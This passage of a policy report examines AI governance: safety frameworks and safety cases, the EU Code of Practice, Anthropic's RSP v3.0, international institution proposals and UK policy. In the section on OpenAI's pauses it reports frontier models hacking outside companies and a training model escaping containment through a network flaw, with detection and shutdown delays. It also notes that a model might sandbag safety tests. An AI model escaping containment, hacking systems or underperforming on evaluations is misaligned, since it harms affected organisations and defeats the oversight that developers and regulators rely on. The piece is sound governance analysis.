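The real trial had 76 or 77 participants in each group. A company that starts from an acceptable level of risk may therefore end up with a capability threshold that no practical experiment can check. In practice, few companies start there. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many safety frameworks did not explicitly connect capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

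### Safety cases

In industries such as nuclear power, an operator must often make a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator looks for flaws in the argument. Applying this approach to AI would put the burden of proof on the developer.

The simplest safety case for a model is that it isn't capable of doing the harm. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, including Schuett and others from AISI, published a template for an "inability" argument about cyberattacks. It has four steps:

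1. List the ways the model could cause serious harm, for example by helping an unskilled criminal shut down a hospital's network.
2. Break each attack into tasks that testers can set, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it.
3. Test the model on these tasks with good tools and prompts, so that it performs about as well as it would for a determined attacker.
4. If the model fails, argue that it could not carry out the real attack, which is harder.

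A critic can challenge any step of the argument. For example, the developer may have overlooked a type of attack or set tasks that differ too much from real hacking, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Such flaws are easier to find in an argument laid out step by step than in a long list of test scores.

An inability argument also stops working once a model passes the tests. Frontier models broke into several companies' real systems in 2026, so their developers can no longer make this argument about hacking. The developers must instead argue that their safeguards will work, which is harder because people and models will look for ways around them.

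### From Seoul to the EU Code of Practice

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, as Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) noted in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*.

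In November 2024, three months before the deadline, GovAI and AISI held a conference near San Francisco on writing these frameworks. It drew about 100 people and 51 papers. GovAI also advises companies directly, but mostly in private, so outsiders can't tell what difference the advice has made.

More than half of the 12 companies with frameworks in late 2025 had announced them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The timing suggests that the Seoul deadline pushed some companies to act, but 12 is fewer than the number that signed. The frameworks differ in how often companies test and how much margin for error they leave, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the planned responses to an unmanageable risk range from pausing development to deleting the model.

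The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turned much of this into a common standard. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that do have a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". A signatory must:

- write a safety framework, keep it up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office
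- assess at least four risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation
- define measurable levels of risk in advance, based at least on capabilities, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable
- protect the model against misuse and theft
- send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it goes on the market, normally with input from independent evaluators
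- decide who in the company is responsible for each part of managing the risk
- report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

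GovAI's connection to the Code is better documented than its connection to any of the laws. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on how companies should manage risk internally. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and giving assurance that the arrangements work. This is close to the three lines of defence model, but that model was already standard in finance. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, so it is impossible to say which parts are Anderljung's.

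Some developers now keep separate documents for legal and voluntary commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Code and California's SB 53. It said its older Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company can therefore weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document it shows to regulators.

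### Clauses about less careful rivals

Several voluntary frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's version, which allows this only after OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the competitor's model has reached one of OpenAI's own danger thresholds. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

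The reasoning is that if a dangerous model is already available to everyone, one company's restraint protects few people and costs it customers. This is sound for a single release. Over a series of releases it can go wrong, because each one raises the level of risk that the next company starts from. If five developers in turn each add 10 per cent to the existing risk, all of them can call their own contribution small, but the total rises by 61 per cent:

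1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the competitor slows this but doesn't stop it. The least careful developer still sets the minimum standard, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic broadened the clause that lets it loosen its own restrictions. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, the policy allowed it if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

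### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this promise.

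Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less responsible companies would take the lead, and it would then lose its ability to do safety research. It had also found that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since that could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. So is a "strong argument" that a model that can dramatically speed up AI research won't make catastrophe much more likely. The old policy committed Anthropic to making such an argument, in effect a safety case, once a model could do the work of a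 junior researcher.

In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining its overall assessment and why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if these add significantly to the risk. A public Roadmap lists its nonbinding safety goals.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative". They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing more in exchange. They also thought that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

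Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and the old promise already had an escape clause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the clause, it would have had to argue that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund preferred that the company honestly state what it would do and give outsiders more information.

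Williams and Freund's argument is persuasive about honesty but weaker about safety. Even a promise that the company might break can make it hesitate, because breaking the promise attracts attention. They conceded that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would not cause the same alarm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not to do anything that would much interfere with its business plans. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

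The new version also omitted cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously listed as a capability it was assessing. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer thought cyber operations were likely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, Anthropic began disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems.

### Grading the new policy

Alaga and colleagues designed a rubric at GovAI for judging frameworks more systematically. It has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators, and graders mark each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They suggested applying it through a survey of experts, a survey followed by a workshop where the experts can change their minds, or an audit with access to confidential information.

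Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gets roughly the grades below under the rubric. They are judgements based on public information, and GovAI has not endorsed them.

| Criterion | Question | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | D | Anthropic itself thinks this needs action by the whole industry |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | C | Frequent reports and revisions, but safeguards specified only for the next level of capability |
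| Feasibility | Can the company meet its commitments? | B | The main protections already exist |
| Compliance | Is it likely to meet them? | B | A responsible officer, an anonymous reporting channel and a yearly outside check |
| Empowerment | Do the staff in charge have enough resources and independence? | D | No minimum staffing or budget for the safety goals |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | B | Risk Reports explain decisions, though Anthropic chooses what to remove |
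| External scrutiny | Do outsiders review the framework and its use? | C | Outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances |

The rubric has a flaw, which is that a company can raise some of its grades by promising less. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its policy became less credible as protection but easier to follow, so one grade falls as another rises. A company that promised almost nothing could get top marks for feasibility and compliance. Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that they had not weighted the criteria. Because people are still in danger when a company complies perfectly with an inadequate policy, credibility should count for more than the other criteria.

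A good grade relative to other companies can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on more than their frameworks, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last even though it had signed the EU Code, so signing it is a poor guide to a company's safety.

Anthropic's yearly outside check is a third-party compliance review, a practice that Aidan Homewood and colleagues, many of them at GovAI, examined in a 2025 paper. An independent reviewer checks whether a company has done what it promised in its framework. If the framework requires tests before staff use a new model, for instance, the reviewer can compare the test dates with the dates when staff got access. The reviewer needs confidential records to do this, so the company runs some risk of leaks and embarrassment. Anthropic's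 review covers the company's main procedural commitments, so a reviewer could find that it had followed every procedure even if the model was too dangerous to release.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

Anthropic had stopped promising to pause, but OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times after its containment had failed. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company halted some training of its next model for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI thought the next model might reach "Critical", the framework's top level for hacking ability, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

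The second pause followed a smaller escape on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the escape within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

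During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

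In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made safety cases part of the company's approach. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The evidence changes at each stage. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on a model to behave well during training, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Frontier training runs have no internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for a way out. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so safety depends much more on how the model behaves.

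According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have made little difference in September, when most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The more useful change is that a job now stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet. A safety case for training would have to show how often the system misses an escape, and how much harm a model could do before the escape is detected.

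GovAI deserves little of the credit for this. Its researchers were among those who argued for AI safety cases in 2024, but OpenAI cited other industries as its model, and its own accidents gave it a strong reason to act. There is also no regulator who can reject a weak argument. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

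Outsiders have begun to see more of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the November document, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, a dispute procedure, and waiting periods to limit conflicts of interest. GovAI's Charnock and her colleagues had recommended similar protections in September. The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model.

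## Proposals for international institutions

Neither an evaluator working inside OpenAI nor the officials who enforce California's law can see what a developer in another country is doing. In the summer of 2023, researchers from GovAI, AI companies and universities published two designs for international institutions.

Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind led the broader paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which describes four possible bodies: a scientific commission, a joint safety research project, a partnership to spread access to AI, and an organisation to set and monitor standards. Ho and colleagues did not claim that these four were the best arrangement, and they gave reasons to doubt each one. Three of the 11 authors, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, and another, Robert Trager, was at GovAI and Oxford.

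### A scientific commission

The Commission on Frontier AI would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science. Governments may have to act on some AI risks before any harm occurs, which is difficult when experts disagree about whether the risks are real.

Ho and colleagues doubted that the IPCC's methods would transfer easily to AI. The IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. Governments might also nominate experts who suited their interests, and the field had no established body of researchers to resist this. A commission with members from around the world would have more legitimacy but might struggle to agree.

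Governments have come closer to building this body than any of the other three. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors. GovAI's Garfinkel and Sam Manning helped write the first full edition, published in January 2025. That August, the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose yearly summary is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Ho and colleagues had recommended the same limit, but they took it from the IPCC, and the UN could have done so too.

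Speed is still a problem. The report's second edition came out in February 2026, about five months before the public learned that AI models had broken into outside companies' systems. A yearly assessment can give governments a common starting point, but it is too infrequent to guide their response to a new incident.

### A joint research project

The AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, or ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own computers and engineers, and would study advanced models under agreements with their developers. Safety research benefits everyone, including companies that don't pay for it, so companies may do too little of it on their own.

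The main difficulty is giving researchers access to models, because a researcher who can examine a model closely may learn how to copy it. Ho and colleagues noted that some research requires only sending questions to a model, and that research on internal structure could use older models. They also worried that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where dangerous models are built.

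The nearest equivalent is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies such as the UK's AISI. It met in San Francisco in November 2024 to discuss how members could align their work on standards and other subjects, according to the law firm RPC. The founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. The network coordinates separate institutes and has no laboratory of its own. It therefore avoids drawing staff away, but it also lacks the scale that copying CERN was meant to achieve.

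### Sharing access and profits

The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues compared it to Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. The Collaborative might, for example, commission models that work in neglected languages and help local businesses use them. Membership could also be a reward for countries that accept safety rules.

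The Collaborative's two aims conflict. A general-purpose model useful enough to help a country develop, or to defend its infrastructure, may also be useful to an attacker, and the Collaborative would give more people access to it. Ho and colleagues also thought that lack of access was only part of the problem, since a country without reliable internet or trained staff gains little from a cheap model. They were unsure whether the money would do more good in ordinary development programmes.

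Open-weight models have since spread access without any such body. This makes access a weaker reward for joining a safety agreement, because a country that refuses can still download a model only months behind the best.

Sharing money may work better. GovAI's later research on benefit sharing distinguished it from sharing computing power or access to AI systems. The most developed proposal for sharing money is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. Under it, AI developers would commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. The commitment costs a company little when it is made, because such profits are unlikely.

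Suppose a company owes nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent on anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so the rates change at $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. On a profit of $600 billion, the company would owe

0.01 × (600 − 120) = $4.8 billion

and on a profit of $2.4 trillion,

0.01 × (1,200 − 120) + 0.20 × (2,400 − 1,200) ≈ $251 billion

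The clause would therefore do very little until a company was far richer than any is today. The strongest reason to doubt the idea is that the company might by then be powerful enough to break its promise. OpenAI once had a cap on investors' returns that had a similar effect, with the excess going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

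The last of Ho and colleagues' models, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they complied. Checks could range from self-reporting by countries to inspections of large data centres, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes at nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues saw three obstacles. International standards usually take years to write, countries might not join, and it would be hard to decide which AI systems to cover when last year's frontier model is already widespread.

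A month later, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out one version in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Two of the 12 authors, Trager and Heim, were at GovAI, and two were at Microsoft. The paper proposed an International AI Organization that would certify governments and leave each government to regulate its own companies. To be certified, a country would need adequate rules and the ability to enforce them. The country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's present threshold, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them. Trager and colleagues left out military AI because they expected agreement on it to take much longer.

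Trager and colleagues modelled their plan on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits countries, but only individual countries can ground aircraft. If the US aviation authority finds that another country does not meet ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines. Under the plan, certified countries would likewise refuse goods that contained, or were developed with, AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

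Suppose Country A has a certificate and Country B does not. B earns $7 billion a year from selling AI products to certified countries, and meeting the standards would cost it $1 billion a year. If the certified countries close their markets to B, it is $6 billion a year better off joining. A might prefer to keep buying B's cheap products and leave enforcement to other countries. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggested making enforcement a condition of certification, so that A would risk its own access to other markets if it let B's goods in.

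The incentive depends on who is in the scheme and what B thinks it would give up, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | B's yearly loss if it stays out | B's yearly cost of joining | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certified countries block B's products | $7 billion | $1 billion | Join |
| A, which accounts for $6.5 billion of B's earnings, has left the scheme | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Stay out |
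| B is a great power and values the lead it would lose by slowing down at $50 billion | $7 billion | $51 billion | Stay out |

Trager and colleagues recognised the danger in the second row: if one large market left, others could follow, because each departure would make membership less valuable to the remaining countries. The third row is closer to the position of the United States and China, which have large markets of their own and each see AI as a source of national power. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so threatening to withhold them would add little, but offering to supply them might achieve more.

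Enforcement is also harder than in aviation because models can be downloaded from abroad without passing through customs. If China had no certificate, American companies that use Chinese open-weight models would have to replace them or risk losing foreign customers. But a foreign government would have trouble finding out which model a company had used.

Trager and colleagues pointed to the success of similar schemes. The number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The compliance figure is weak evidence, because a country can adopt every recommended rule while criminals launder as much as before. Trager and colleagues noted that the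 FATF's effect on laundering is hard to assess. The aviation figures don't separate the effect of the International Civil Aviation Organization's work from that of better aircraft.

By late 2026, no global body had the power to certify governments or inspect frontier developers. The US, Britain and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024. It is the first legally binding AI treaty, according to RPC, but it contains no trade penalties like those Trager and colleagues proposed.

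### Which problems need an international answer

Countries don't need a common policy on every aspect of AI. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration that included GovAI, compared nine policy areas by whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape rules by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together.

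They found strong benefits from international work in five areas: oversight of companies that supply compute, ways to show where digital content came from, model testing, incident monitoring, and risk management procedures. For example, if a model escaped from a test in California and attacked a company in France, French officials would need to know quickly, and a common format for incident reports would help. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, bias, and the distribution of chips.

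The result for chips is surprising, since Trager and colleagues wanted countries to control chip exports together. Perhaps so few countries make advanced chips and the machines that make them that a few governments can act without a global organisation.

### The Baruch Plan as a test

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a GovAI working paper, examines why the most ambitious attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control failed. That attempt, made in 1946, concerned the atomic bomb, which only the United States had at the time.

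In March 1946 a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drew up what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would not work, because the same materials and plants could serve peaceful or military purposes. They proposed that a UN authority own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the system collapsed, no country would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its territory.

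Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN negotiations, made the plan much tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources as a first step, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and keep the veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support.

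Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that the negotiations would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Control had to come in stages, and any order of stages helped one side. If the Soviet Union revealed its uranium and factories first, the United States could abandon the deal and keep the information, or use it to choose targets. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin was in any case committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

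There was also much confusion. One American war plan in January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Oppenheimer's group had hoped that engineers could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical. Proposals to govern AI through special features in chips could also prove impractical.

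Trager and colleagues' design partly meets this test. A country's own regulator would inspect its AI companies, so foreign inspectors would not see their secrets. For example, a company that had found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute would not have to reveal it to an international body whose staff might pass it on. But rivals would get less assurance, because the United States would have to trust Chinese regulators to restrain Chinese developers, and China would have to trust American ones. That trust would be especially hard to establish when a government badly wants its own companies to win.

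The order of stages would matter for AI too. An immediate freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would have reason to refuse. If American developers slowed first, they would risk giving up their advantage before knowing whether China would keep its word, which is the kind of risk Baruch tried to avoid.

### Disputes about the nuclear comparison

Zaidi and Dafoe warned against pushing the comparison too far. An AI agreement looks harder to reach in several respects. Private companies lead AI development, and AI is already in use throughout the economy, so controls would disrupt far more than in 1946. Hidden AI work is harder to detect than a nuclear test. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima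 and Nagasaki, while the worst AI accidents are still hypothetical. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought relations between the great powers were less hostile than in 1946, but that advantage has since shrunk.

Other critics think the search for a single powerful agency is misguided. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that AI presents too many kinds of problem, involving too many kinds of actor, for one global body to handle, and expected a set of overlapping institutions. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a legal study, places proposals for an AI agency in an old tradition of entrusting new technology to international experts. In 1944, American international lawyers discussed an international air force that could strike aggressors anywhere, but enthusiasm for it waned within months. This history is a reason for caution, but ICAO dates from the same period and still works, perhaps because it required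 much less of governments.

Supporters of strong controls point to later treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the best precedents because both combine legal duties with inspections. The failure of the Baruch Plan also did not prevent more limited measures such as the IAEA, which began work in 1957 with much weaker powers than the plan had proposed (*you need to know about the baruch plan*, LessWrong, 2026).

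The nuclear treaty is a poor precedent in one important way, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and its inspections mainly check other countries. An AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders in AI, since the most dangerous models are likely to be theirs. The chemical weapons treaty is a closer precedent because it bans the weapons for all its members. But Ho and colleagues noted that the negotiations over its verification were difficult, and that those for biological weapons failed.

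According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could now or soon verify how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how much is used to train models rather than run them. Most proposals for international institutions rely on such checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, assumes that AI progress will continue to depend heavily on more compute. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute makes that assumption less secure.

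### From summits to an agreed pace

The summits that followed Bletchley have not produced an institution of this kind. Companies made their safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. India hosted another in New Delhi a year later. The title changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi, as the hosts gave more room to investment and economic development.

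In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for something stronger. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to control how fast AI takes over the work of improving AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed four ways to do it, beginning in the United States:

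- Pause all work that makes frontier models more capable, as a stopgap.
- Require each company to spend at least, say, 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else.
- Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors decide whether each company is below it.

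They considered the risk limit the best option in principle, but the hardest to carry out well. Their example was a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month. Over a year, a company that stayed just below that limit would create a risk of about

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 per cent

which few people would accept, and nobody can yet measure such a risk to within a percentage point. The compute rules are cruder, but auditors could check them from records.

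Lifland and colleagues used to put international agreement first. They now think it may be better to start with American law, partly because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. Toner, Xiao and Ding made a similar "slipstream" argument in 2023.

Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies gives it a chance to raise the subject with the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to lead on global safeguards against losing control of AI, but adds that it needs both countries' support. They are also the two countries that could best afford to ignore a trade penalty.

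## GovAI's part in British AI policy

Britain's reputation as a leader in AI safety dates from November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit and founded the first government institute for testing frontier models. GovAI had close ties to both. It advised officials, lent staff to the science department and spoke at the summit. Three years later Britain still has no law on frontier AI, although GovAI's researchers have argued for one and the Labour Party promised one before it took office in 2024.

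### The events of 2023

| Date | What the government did | What GovAI had published by then |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators | A paper on when to restrict AI's capabilities to prevent misuse |
| June | Announced the summit and gave its AI taskforce a safety role | The survey on developers' practices, and the joint paper on testing for extreme risks |
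| September | Renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce | *Frontier AI Regulation* and the two designs for international institutions |
| November | Held the summit and turned the Taskforce into AISI | A post on what the summit should try to achieve |

The white paper came out before most of the GovAI papers that bear on it, and ministers took a very different view from the one in those papers. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy written at GovAI, quotes the government's judgement that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models.

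The mood changed within three months. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause on training runs larger than GPT-4. Its signatories included Ó hÉigeartaigh, now on GovAI's board, and Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced a summit in June and put Hogarth in charge of the £100 million taskforce, which had begun that spring to build up Britain's own AI capabilities.

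None of this depended on GovAI. A House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit on the ethical use of AI in April 2018, before Dafoe released his research agenda. The company chiefs could make their case to Sunak directly, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor, led the preparations for the 2023 summit.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU, acknowledging risks from frontier AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing models. Shortly before the summit, Sunak had said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not rush to regulate.

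AISI's job was to test advanced models so that rapid progress would not surprise the government. Its budget was far larger than those of its American and EU equivalents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that it moved as fast as a start-up. AISI had no legal power to demand access to models, so it relied on companies to grant it.

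GovAI says it gave British policymakers extensive advice that year, including memos, but does not say what the memos recommended. It also says its survey of experts circulated widely among policymakers in Britain and the EU. It lists testimony to the US Congress and the interim International AI Safety Report as the official uses of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The British government published the interim report, but only in May 2024, six months after it founded AISI.

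### GovAI staff in government

GovAI has also placed people inside government through secondments, which are temporary postings to other organisations. After serving as GovAI's deputy director, Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as a senior policy specialist. GovAI gives no dates for the post, so it is hard to connect it with any particular decision.

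In 2023 GovAI lent staff to the science department to help it carry out its plans. In 2024 some of its team worked there and others worked at AISI. In 2025 GovAI lent more staff to outside bodies, including the science department. This shows that officials valued their help, but secondees work under a department's direction, so it doesn't show that they changed its policy.

Jade Leung headed research and partnerships at GovAI during its Oxford years, then moved to OpenAI to work on governance, where she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. She joined the Taskforce in autumn 2023, a few months after the paper came out, and later became AISI's chief technology officer. By November 2025 she was also the prime minister's AI adviser. That month, she and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke at a GovAI event on the two years since Bletchley.

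Leung's career is the strongest link between GovAI and the British government, because she co-wrote the 2023 proposal and was in a position to advise on whether to adopt it. But she came to the Taskforce from OpenAI, and AISI was recruiting heavily from AI companies, so her experience at a frontier developer may have mattered more to the government than her years at GovAI.

### The complaint about present harms

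Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak that the Trades Union Congress helped to organise. They objected that big technology companies had too much influence over the event and that the workers and communities most affected by AI had too little. They wrote that AI was already harming many people, for instance when an algorithm got someone sacked or a lender judged an applicant by postcode.

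The government had said in September that its focus on frontier AI was not meant to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, which it thought other international bodies and national policies could handle better.

That answer is fair only if those other policies work. In Britain they were mostly the white paper's plan for existing regulators to apply general principles. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, called the plan "toothless exhortation". The critics therefore had a good case even if the extreme risks were real.

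The complaint also applies to GovAI, whose advice to Britain in 2023 was mainly about frontier models. Its later work is broader. Ritchie and colleagues recommend updating discrimination law to cover decisions made by algorithms and clarifying who is liable when an AI agent breaks the law.

The same argument continued in 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms such as damage to mental health. But she also cited reports of cyberattacks by AI agents on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Loss of control over AI, which had sounded remote to many people in 2023, was now partly a present harm.

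### A regulator for frontier AI

In their 2025 study, Ritchie and colleagues proposed an independent regulator for the companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies would have three duties:

- avoid imposing intolerable risks on society when they develop or release a model
- protect their models from theft
- give relevant information to regulators, users and the companies that build on their models.

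The proposal is "principles-based" in the sense used in GovAI's earlier paper *From Principles to Rules*. To meet the second duty, for example, a company would choose its own security measures and show that they could stop likely thieves. The regulator could order improvements if it was not convinced.

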